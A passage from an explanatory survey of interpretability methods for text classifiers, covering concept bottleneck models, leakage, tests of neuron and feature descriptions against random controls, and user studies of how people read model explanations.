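| Gated network, adjective scores | 0.781 | 0.693 | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.739 | 0.685 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large, fine-tuned (opaque) | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for the class directly | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.270 | 0.203 | 0.438 | 0.424 |

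The researchers' main model is the gated network, which beats the opaque transformer on two collections and comes within three points of it on average. They overstate its transparency by calling it fully transparent. The network first multiplies each adjective's score by a gate that depends on all the other scores, then passes the results through a hidden layer with ReLU. An adjective therefore has no fixed weight, just as *good* had none in the two-word network with *not*. Logistic regression on the same scores does have fixed weights, and on average it scores only 1.5 points lower than the gated network. Its main weakness is CONAN, where it trails the transformer by 14 points. Adjectives are apparently poor at showing whether a reply uses facts, humour or a question.

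The last row shows that the trained layer matters a great deal. The same language model does much worse when it predicts the class directly, without any labelled examples.

Fifteen colleagues of the researchers judged the relevance of the five adjectives that mattered most for each of a set of CONAN predictions. They rated 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. For replies that work by asking a question, they rated 45% irrelevant.

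### Units first, names afterwards

A fixed list of concepts can omit something the task needs. The model in *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) therefore learns its units during training, and they are named afterwards. The model still counts as a bottleneck because its final prediction uses only these units.

For two of their four tasks they start from RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers, and attach a small module to each layer. At every token, the module turns the layer's vector h into 56 values:

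c = W_up ReLU(W_down h + b_down) + b_up

It then computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each value and multiplies the two:

g = sigmoid((W_g c + b_g) / τ)

gated value = g × c

The gate lets a unit contribute strongly at one token and almost nothing at the next. The constant τ sets how sharply the gates open and close. A weighted average over the tokens gives one value per unit and layer, or 12 × 56 = 672 values per text. For each class, another small network computes a weight for each layer. The model uses these weights to sum the layers and passes the resulting 56 numbers to a linear layer.

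Each unit's contribution to a class is then the product of three numbers: the layer's weight, the unit's value and the unit's weight for that class. For example, 0.4 × (−1.5) × (−2.0) = +1.2. As this example shows, a negative value can be evidence for a class, so every unit needs one name for its high values and another for its low ones. Unit 17 in layer 3 and unit 17 in layer 9 also share one weight per class, even though they have different names and may respond to different things.

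This bottleneck is not narrow, since RoBERTa's own final vector has only 768 numbers. To make the units easier to read, Ranjbar and colleagues add training penalties for large values, evidence spread over many units, gates that are always open, and units that duplicate each other. Another penalty is meant to stop one unit from responding to unrelated passages.

In the next table, the opaque model is RoBERTa for the first and third tasks and ModernBERT, a newer transformer, for toxic comments. GoEmotions is a collection of comments labelled with 28 emotion categories.

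| Task and measure | Opaque model | Units trained together with the transformer | Units added to a finished, frozen transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, macro F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.509 |
| Toxic comments, F1 for "toxic" | 0.716 | 0.708 | not tested |
| AG News, accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |

Training the units together with the transformer lowers the score on GoEmotions by more than six points, mostly because of rare emotions. The F1 score fell by an average of 12 points for emotions with fewer than 100 test comments, but by only three for the two most common ones. The frozen version recovers most of the loss, but like the sparse layers of Wong and colleagues, it's a new classifier and doesn't explain the original one. On AG News, CB-LLM reached 94.5% and HI-Concept 94.7% in the same comparison, so the four broad news topics are too easy to show which method is better.

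### The ablation test and the names

To check that the model uses its units, Ranjbar and colleagues find the ten that most support the correct label, set them to zero and run the rest of the model again. They compare the resulting drop in the label's probability with the drop after removing the same number of random units. On GoEmotions, the average drop was 0.283 for the top units and 0.001 for random ones. For the comment "Lol! But I love your last name though. XD", the probability of amusement fell from 0.87 to 0.11 when the top units were removed.

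The table shows the difference between the two drops, which the researchers call the gap. For AG News, they measured the probability of the predicted class.

| Model | GoEmotions | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Units with the extra penalties | 0.282 | 0.395 |
| Same units, trained only to classify | 0.368 | 0.049 |
| Units added to a frozen transformer | 0.464 | 0.426 |
| CB-LLM | not tested | 0.309 |
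| HI-Concept | not tested | 0.830 |

On GoEmotions, the control model without the penalties has the larger gap, even though its units are more redundant and its evidence is more spread out, so a large gap doesn't show that units are readable. Ranjbar and colleagues accept this and treat the gap only as evidence that the model relies on the units. Random removal is an easy comparison even for that purpose. Ten units are about 1.5% of the 672, and many of the others have values close to zero, so removing them changes little. Removing ten equally active units that support other labels would be a harder comparison.

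The number of units a reader must look at also varies. In the toxicity model, the ten strongest units account for 96% of the total activity, so ten names could summarise most of what reaches the linear layer. On GoEmotions, the ten strongest account for only 13%.

The names come from three smaller language models. Two each propose a name based on the phrases and example texts that raise or lower a unit's activation, and the third picks one. For each of the three classification tasks, an automated audit checked 100 names three times against the same evidence. It accepted 65% of the names under a strict standard and 71% under a looser one, so readers should expect about a third of the names to be wrong or incomplete. One unit labelled "Politics" responded mainly to sport, with phrases such as "Champions League" and "knee". Another label, "Cake Day Celebration", was incomplete because its unit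 also responded to *wish*, *heart* and *home*.

The researchers also used the units to make the toxicity model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. They froze the whole model and learned one multiplier per unit and label, plus small changes to the biases. Swapping the identity group named in a comment then changed the toxicity score by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. The F1 score for "toxic" fell by one point, and the model became worse at ranking toxic comments about a group above harmless comments about other things. As in *NeuronTune*, the researchers used a formula to choose what to turn down, so the repair didn't depend on the units' names being right.

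### Random strings as concepts

Concept names are useful only if they constrain what the model does. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that in several popular image models they don't. These models compute their concept scores by multiplying the extractor's vector f by a learned matrix W_c. A second matrix, W_F, turns the scores into class scores. With the biases left out, the two multiplications collapse into one:

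W_F (W_c f) = (W_F W_c) f = W f

The result is an ordinary dense layer on an opaque vector. Training can set W_F so that the product is close to the W that would have worked best, and the concepts in between drop out of the calculation.

For example, the vector f = (3, 1) and a class with ideal weights (2, −1) give a score of 5. We then add two "concepts" with random letters for names and arbitrary directions.

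| "Concept" | Direction | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeoxs | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| mdacdbud | (1, −1) | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Class score** | | | | **5** |

The class score is the same for this text and every other text, because 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1) = (2, −1). This generalises the rotation argument. Matching every possible W exactly requires at least as many independent concept directions as the vector has coordinates. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that even a randomly initialised concept layer is sufficient if it is wide enough. With fewer concepts than coordinates, the classifier can use only some directions of the vector, but those may be enough for an easy task, such as one with two classes, which needs only one good direction.

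Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The linear model classified more than 85% of images correctly when its concepts were random strings, and also when they were terms from Roman law. Switching to sensible concepts made almost no difference to its accuracy. A table of its decisions would still look just like an explanation, with a concept, a score and a weight on each line.

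To fix this, they put a ReLU inside the part that computes the concept scores. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to roughly 60%, so the choice of concepts now matters. But 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, probably because the last two matrices still collapse into one. The new concept scores are W₂ ReLU(W₁f), so the class scores are (W_F W₂) ReLU(W₁f). The classifier can no longer act as a linear layer on f, but it can act as one on the hidden units behind the concepts. It is limited because those hidden units learned only to predict concept scores.

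The ReLU also made the model less accurate. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by training the last layer to imitate an unrestricted linear classifier on the same image vectors. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the unrestricted classifier.

They also propose a way to check a list of concepts before any training. For each picture, they take the 100 most similar concepts, convert the similarities into probabilities and calculate the entropy. The entropy is highest, at about 4.61, when all 100 concepts fit equally well, and lower when a few stand out. On ImageNet100, sensible concepts scored 3.66, concepts from Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The measure was less useful on photographs of birds, where attributes people had chosen for those birds scored 4.31 and concepts from Roman law 4.49.

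### Leakage through the decimals

A concept model can also fail through leakage, even if its matrices don't collapse. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as information about the class that passes through the concept layer but isn't contained in the concept labels.

Suppose every review in a collection mentions the staff. The correct value of "mentions the staff" is then always 1, so the concept can't help to classify the reviews. But if training rewards the concept unit for helping with the classification, the unit may learn to give 0.95 to favourable reviews and 0.85 to unfavourable ones. Both are close to 1, so the concept scores look accurate. With a weight of 100 and a bias of −90, the dense layer turns them into +5 and −5 and classifies every review correctly. A reader would conclude that mentioning the staff is excellent evidence of a favourable review.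 If that reader corrected a score of 0.85 to the true value of 1, the class score would rise to +10 and an unfavourable review would be classified as favourable.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses two tests that would catch this. The first randomly shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The labels then contain nothing useful, so accuracy should fall to chance, and anything higher is leakage. The second replaces the model's concept scores with the correct values. Accuracy should stay the same or rise if the model uses what the concepts mean. In the staff example, accuracy would fall, and it would drop to 50% if half the reviews are favourable.

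*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists several causes of leakage and ways to reduce it. Training the concepts and the task together produced a lot of leakage even when the concepts were kept uncorrelated. Leakage can also arise when the list of concepts is too short for the task, because encoding extra information in the scores can then improve the model's predictions. Some researchers therefore add unnamed units or a side channel that bypasses the concepts. This may reduce leakage into the named scores, but part of every decision then depends on unnamed inputs.

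Other researchers treat each concept as a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives this approach little support. One of its measures of leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the true concept does, which should be zero. It was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.108 for a probabilistic one, although each figure comes from a single training run. A third model scored 0.002, but this low score is worth little because the model predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

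Two image models change the design more thoroughly. One, by Shi and colleagues, drops the fitted linear layer. It scores the picture and the name of each class on the same concepts, multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds up the largest products. The weights for a class depend on what its name means, so the model can't fit arbitrary weights to a random concept layer. Accuracy was about four points below that of CLIP, a standard opaque model, after adaptation to each collection. The concept layers are still trained for correct classification, so some leakage remains possible.

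Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use a language model to caption each picture and train a text classifier on the captions alone. They call this free of leakage by construction. At least the classifier receives only words that a person can read. But a person then has to understand the text classifier, which is the problem this design was supposed to avoid.

### Which text models are exposed

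The algebra applies to any vector, so it may also apply to text classifiers such as CB-LLM. CB-LLM's similarity scores are a linear map of the text's embedding, which is multiplied by a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the concept names. A linear layer fitted directly to these scores would have the weakness that Tapli and colleagues describe. CB-LLM instead trains a concept layer to reproduce the scores, so it may share the weakness, depending on whether there is a non-linear step before the dense layer. Replacing its concepts with random strings would be a simple way to test this.

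The adjective model is safer. Llama computes each score through many non-linear steps, as the answer to a separate question, and its weights stay fixed. It therefore can't learn to encode the class in its scores, as the unit for staff did. But the scores still contain more than their names suggest. In one example from HS-CS, the adjectives *sexist* and *gender discriminatory* scored high for a comment that was merely insulting, although they described the earlier comment it replied to.

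The scores also depend on how the question is worded. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added a definition of the adjective to the question, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.63 on GermEval and 0.59 on TSNH. If the scores reflected only the adjective's meaning, adding a definition should have changed them less. Rounding every score to yes or no and retraining the classifier would show how much of its accuracy depends on finer differences between scores.

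Many of the adjectives are also interchangeable. Performance stopped improving at around 100 randomly chosen adjectives, and shuffling one adjective's scores among the texts usually had almost no effect. The clearest exception was *insulting* on GermEval, where shuffling lowered performance by 3.7 points. Because the adjectives overlap so much, the weight of a single one means little by itself, as with any correlated features.

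Gated Concept Adapters avoid the exact collapse because the gates and the averaging over tokens are non-linear. Leakage in the strict sense doesn't apply to them either, since there are no concept labels to compare the scores with. But the units learned to carry whatever helps with the task, and nothing in the training ties them to the names they were given later.

### Concepts inside a language model

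Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build concepts into a language model from the start of its training. Their company, Guide Labs, first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. It then trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. The resulting model, Steerling-8B, has a concept module between the transformer and the layer that scores possible next words. The score of each word y is an exact sum:

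score(y) = contributions of all concepts to y + residual(y)

The residual is the part that no concept accounts for. Such a model could classify reviews by comparing its scores for the answers *positive* and *negative*. Suppose the concepts give *positive* a lead of 2.1. If the residual adds 0.4, the concepts explain most of the decision. But if the residual is −3.0, the model answers *negative* even though the concepts favor *positive*. The residual is a kind of side channel, but a reader can see how large it is, as with the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder.

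The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark results of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with models of different sizes, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the loss didn't grow with scale. Larger models also routed more of their predictions through the concepts. This is encouraging, because one might have expected larger models to bypass the concepts more.

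An exact sum doesn't guarantee correct names. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit called "sports" that also contains information about gender. The unit's contribution to a word's score would be exactly right, and turning the unit down would change that score exactly as predicted. But the name would leave out gender, so someone checking a biography classifier for gender bias would have no reason to look at the unit.

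### Neurons as ready-made concepts

If the neurons of existing language models are as easy to describe as some 2026 work suggests, one could skip the concept layer and search the neurons' descriptions for what the task needs. Shone and Dunlap tried this for harmful text in November 2026, picking neurons by their descriptions and using them as detectors. The detectors beat keyword search but usually did not beat trained classifiers.

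Both results make sense. A keyword search misses any threat that avoids the listed words, whereas a neuron can respond to the same idea in different wording. A trained classifier can combine thousands of units to best separate the labelled examples, including units that nobody would have picked from a description. A detector chosen by description is also only as good as that description, and the dictionary feature for living rooms that ignored French shows how a good description can fail on new texts. But such a neuron wasn't trained on harmful and harmless examples, so it can't have learned to encode the answer in its decimals. That may justify some lost accuracy for someone who wants to know what a detector responds to.

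## How can the description of a feature be tested?

A description can fit ten out of ten examples and still be false. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the smaller BERT model, without fine-tuning it, and kept the final vector at the marker's position. For selected coordinates of this vector, they read the ten sentences with the highest values in each source. They call the coordinates neurons; these are the 768 features that BERT provides for classification. The table shows their findings for feature 221.

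| Source | Sentences with the highest values |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or a briefcase |

Someone who had read only the Quora questions would have described the feature as "meanings of songs", with good examples to support it.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Two people judged each set.

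| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | One found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a feature | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators clearly saw real patterns, but the patterns changed with the collection the text came from. On average, a feature had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions seemed as meaningful as features, as one would expect if the axes of BERT's final vector are largely arbitrary.

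Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the four sources occupy separate regions of the vector space, so a feature's highest values come from a different region in each source. Second, sentences on the same subject lie close together within a region, so the top ten sentences are often neighbours that share a subject, whatever the feature encodes. Similarly, people in the northernmost villages of Italy mostly speak German and those in the northernmost villages of Finland often speak Sámi, but latitude doesn't encode either language. Third, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others.

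Some features did behave consistently. The researchers sorted each source's sentences into five groups by a feature's value and counted how often common words occurred in each group. For about 1.6% of feature-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent in all four sources as the feature's value rose, or steadily less frequent in all four. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen about once in 100 million pairs.

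### Predicting which texts activate a feature

The simplest test is to use the description to predict which texts activate the feature. Two numbers describe the result:

precision = (texts that fit the description and activate the feature) / (texts that fit the description)

recall = (texts that fit the description and activate the feature) / (texts that activate the feature)

Suppose a feature is active in exactly 20 of 1,000 restaurant reviews, the ones that complain about a long wait for food. Five of the 20 are about pizza. In total, 100 reviews complain about the service, including all 20.

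| Description | Reviews that fit | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about waiting for food | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Complains about the service | 100 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 92% |
| Complains about waiting for pizza | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98.5% |
| Is written in Latin | 0 | undefined | 0 | 98% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a description that fits no review gets a higher accuracy than one that is too broad. The F1 score is 0.33 for the description that is too broad and 0.40 for the one about pizza.

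Researchers often show people the texts that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so a broad description such as "complains about the service" would score perfectly. Word clouds have the same weakness because they omit suppressed phrases.

Adding random texts to the test does little to expose a description that is too broad. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for their neuron descriptions had this problem. If the test consists of the 20 active reviews and 20 random inactive ones, only one or two of the inactive ones will be complaints about the service, so the overly broad description still reaches about 96% accuracy. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes tools for describing units automatically, also calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. Complaints about rude waiters would be a much harder test.

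Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit. Starting from correct labels, they either removed half of them, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added as many false labels as there were true ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. Recall never fell when they added false labels, and accuracy fell for only 24% of the units when they removed true ones. Only five measures passed, including F1 and the correlation between predicted and actual values. Most failures involved units that are rarely active, as features for specific subjects usually are.

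### Simulating the values

A harder test is to use the description to predict how strongly a unit responds, not just whether it responds. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated this test with GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

1. The researchers run many texts through GPT-2 XL and collect those that activate the neuron most. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, they used the top 20 of 50,000.
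2. GPT-4 sees these texts with the neuron's values and writes a short description.
3. GPT-4 then receives only the description and other texts, and predicts the neuron's value at every token.
4. The score is the correlation between predicted and real values, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

A description can correlate highly with a feature's activations even if it doesn't account for the weak ones. One dictionary feature in Kerrigan and colleagues' news classifier responded to nuclear weapons but also, weakly, to other conflicts. The made-up values below show how well the description "nuclear weapons" might fit a similar feature.

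| Article | Real value | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | 10 | 10 |
| Warheads | 9 | 10 |
| Border clash | 3 | 0 |
| Peace talks | 3 | 0 |
| Football | 0 | 0 |
| New phone | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.95, although the description misses two of the four articles that activate the feature. Those two activate it weakly, but a dense layer multiplies weak and strong values by the same weight. If articles about ordinary conflicts are 20 times as common as articles about nuclear weapons, most of the feature's total contribution comes from texts that the description leaves out.

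OpenAI's project summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored poorly, though over 1,000 had descriptions scoring at least 0.8.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues then audited 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8 (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023). They had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each description, and searched a large collection for texts that activated the neuron. The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron with the description "days of the week" did not activate on *Thursday* in a test sentence but activated on a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. Among these neurons, a higher GPT-4 score did not go with a better audit result.

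This is partly because each of GPT-4's scores used only ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but only a text containing "2001" can reveal the error. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of including one.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test. Over 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Someone testing a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" has to decide whether it covers pasta, and that choice can make the description look better or worse.

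Bills and colleagues had a stricter score as well. They put the simulated values into the network in place of the real ones and measured how much the output changed:

score = 1 − (change with simulated values) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

If the simulated values change the output by 0.05 and the average value changes it by 0.20, the score is 0.75. Errors that affect the output lower this score more than harmless ones do. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues reported is a measure of this kind. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation.

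### Writing new texts

A tester can't use existing texts to separate patterns that always occur together. If every Quora question about the meaning of a song contains a quoted title, no sample of Quora questions will show whether the topic or the quoted title activates feature 221. To separate them, the tester can write questions with quoted film titles, questions about songs without quotation marks, and encyclopedia entries about songs.

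Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC that automates part of this. A language model summarises the phrases that activate a unit most, then writes new texts that fit the summary. The score is the unit's average value on these texts minus its average on unrelated texts, divided by the standard deviation. For example, with averages of 2.4 and 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the score is 2.5. SASC found the right description for 88% of artificial units whose meaning the researchers knew. This fell to about 67% when they added noise or restricted the collection of phrases.

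Descriptions that are too narrow pass this test easily. In the earlier example, every new complaint about waiting for pizza would activate the feature, but the test would not show that complaints about waiting for soup do too. EleutherAI points out that a language model may also leave out groups of examples. For the description "stop", it might write many sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". New texts are therefore most useful if the tester also looks for texts that should not activate the unit, and changes one property at a time.

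### Switching the unit off

Unlike these tests, ablation shows what the network does with a unit, but in a classifier's last layer it tests the unit's weight rather than its description. In the earlier restaurant example, setting "complaints about the wait" to zero raises the positive class's lead by 0.70, and it would raise it by the same amount if the feature actually responded to the word *Tuesday*.

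The description predicts only which texts will change when the feature is switched off. If it is right, switching the feature off should raise the scores of reviews that complain about the wait and not change the scores of otherwise similar reviews. Ranjbar and colleagues showed through targeted ablation that their model relied on its units, but about a third of the names checked in their audit still failed.

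Researchers can also replace a unit's value inside the extractor with its value for another text. Huang and colleagues used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than random ones. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so the network did contain useful neurons that were missed when using the descriptions. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to produce the expected answer.

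If ablating a unit changes nothing, that doesn't prove the unit is irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example with two units that both copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either unit is active. Switching off one unit changes nothing, because the other still passes the input on to the output. But if the input is 0, setting one unit to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that the unit affects it. Earlier layers often have this kind of redundancy, but the dense layer doesn't, because every feature adds its own term to the score.

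As with the *John* neuron, a correct description of what activates a unit can also leave out its purpose. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or help count sentences. For a classifier's features, the dense layer's weights show part of this purpose. "Mentions of a religion" may describe a feature perfectly, but only the weights show whether such mentions count towards "toxic" or "non-toxic". Neurons deeper in the extractor have no weights linking them directly to the classes.

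### Descriptions of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and they had deliberately not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of a network and calculating

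p = (1 + random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + all random copies)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 8/101, or 0.08. If none do, p is 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual limit of 0.05, provided none of them match.

In one experiment, linear classifiers predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using the average vector at each layer of BERT. At every layer, they did far better than guessing. Repeating the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights helps separate what training added from what was already in the words. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in the random copies, although later layers came closer to a significant difference. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so the average retains some information about which words occur, and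 a linear classifier can use it much like a bag of words. For parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model did beat the random copies.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of different sizes and, as a control, on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described a sample of dictionary features from each. The model then received texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger Pythia models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

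However, dictionary features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of features for more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models.

A reply to the online question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* ("SAE" means sparse autoencoder) makes much the same point. It accepts the result as valid but attributes part of it to the scoring procedure, and notes that all three of the random network's features sampled in the paper's appendix responded to a single token. Such features are easy to describe. "Responds to *Thursday*" can be completely true of a feature in a random network, so the scores can be correct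 without measuring whether the network learned anything.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the directions of the dictionary features at random values, another kept them close to random values, and a third fixed the encoder's weights. The descriptions of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The restricted versions also worked about as well as ordinary ones for editing the model's behaviour. Some of them could still learn, since directions in the "close to random" version could turn by up to 37 degrees. Even so, the result fits the finding that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its features. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary feature is one of the model's own units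 of computation.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts, some much rarer than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the concepts, mostly the most common ones, though they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth kind, top-k, recovered 43%.

A simple control of this kind would be enough for FIND. Crowd workers could rate word clouds from a convolutional network with random filters, mixed in with those from the trained network. If they confidently assigned classes to both kinds, their confidence would be weak evidence of what the trained filters had learned.

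### Which texts to test on

The choice of texts also affects how interpretable a whole network seems. A feature that responds to both melted cheese and requests for a refund seems to have only one meaning in a collection of recipes. Researchers who count single-purpose units in a narrow collection will therefore overcount them. Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing a description on different texts from those used to write it, but this doesn't help if both sets come from the same source. For example, testing on a new sample of Quora questions would not have exposed the illusion in BERT.

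In November 2026, testingthewaters used this point against the claim that neurons in current language models are mostly clean. People want to understand networks partly because networks do unexpected things in new situations, so a description should be judged by how well it predicts behaviour there. At a minimum, testingthewaters suggests, an explanation should help people predict what the model will do better than they could by reading the prompt. The proposed test texts include gibberish, jailbreaks, the instructions that companies give their models, and rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour.

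testingthewaters reported no measurements, so it is still open how much the neuron results would change on such texts. The experiment on BERT doesn't settle this either, because it examined the final vector and not the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. For a classifier, the relevant texts are easier to choose. Someone who has described a spam filter's features using last year's mail can check the descriptions on this month's.

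## How much of a classifier can a person take in?

Even if every description of a classifier's features passes such tests, a person still has to read the descriptions, remember enough of them and work out what they imply for a new text. Experiments with people suggest that this becomes hard with far fewer features than a transformer has.

### The labour of reading

FIND asked ten people about each word cloud. The table extends that scheme to larger models, assuming 30 seconds per answer.

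| Model | Features | Answers needed | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 30 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| Smaller BERT model | 768 | 7,680 | 64 hours |
| Dictionary of SAEfarer's size | 6,144 | 61,440 | 512 hours |

BERT's features can be negative as well as positive, so each would need two word clouds, doubling the work to 15,360 answers and 128 hours. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues saw this labour as a limitation of their method. But at $15 an hour, even 512 hours would cost $7,680, which many companies could afford for an important classifier, though they might have to pay again each time they retrain it.

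Even if hundreds of people divide the work, though, none of them will understand the whole classifier. One person would need 17 hours to read all 6,144 finished descriptions at ten seconds each, and would have forgotten most of them by the end. A sparse dense layer shortens the list, which raises the question of how short it has to be for one person to take in.

### Two weights, eight weights and six concepts

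Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 people. In the first, participants guessed what a model would predict for a New York apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms and the distance from the subway. Only some participants saw the weights. All versions made the same prediction for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from what people saw.

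People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, and those who saw all eight weights did worst. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was too high, and people who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who saw none. A repeat with typical US prices gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the difference. This fits the researchers' explanation that the weights overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing how odd the apartment was.

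All eight features had everyday names, so the descriptions did not cause the participants' difficulty. The participants were lay people with a few minutes of practice, and a developer who works with a classifier every day would probably do better. But even the small convolutional network has 30 features, and anyone checking it for errors also has to notice unusual texts.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that used a simpler display, with models that had only six concepts. With a model's help, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and another 342 tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The table shows how often people were right.

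| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People classified emails better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. Concepts did seem to help when the model was wrong. People who saw them but couldn't change them classified 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This is the opposite of the apartment result, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. One possible reason is that the display marked each concept as detected or not, so people could compare it with the email without doing arithmetic.

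About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right, so they used the option sensibly. But they were right about 82% of the emails where they changed something and 83% of the others. For sparrows, the figures were 88% and 79%. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to recognise. People can agree more easily on whether a sparrow has a striped chest than on whether an email creates time pressure, and text classifiers often depend on vaguer concepts like the second.

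### Predicting the next decision

An explanation of one decision is of limited use if people can't apply it to other texts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared nine ways of picking out the words or phrases behind a convolutional network's decisions, including two that picked at random. They had 367 people work on product reviews and 121 on scientific abstracts. Confident answers scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and unsure answers scored 0.5 or −0.5. The highest-scoring method differed from task to task.

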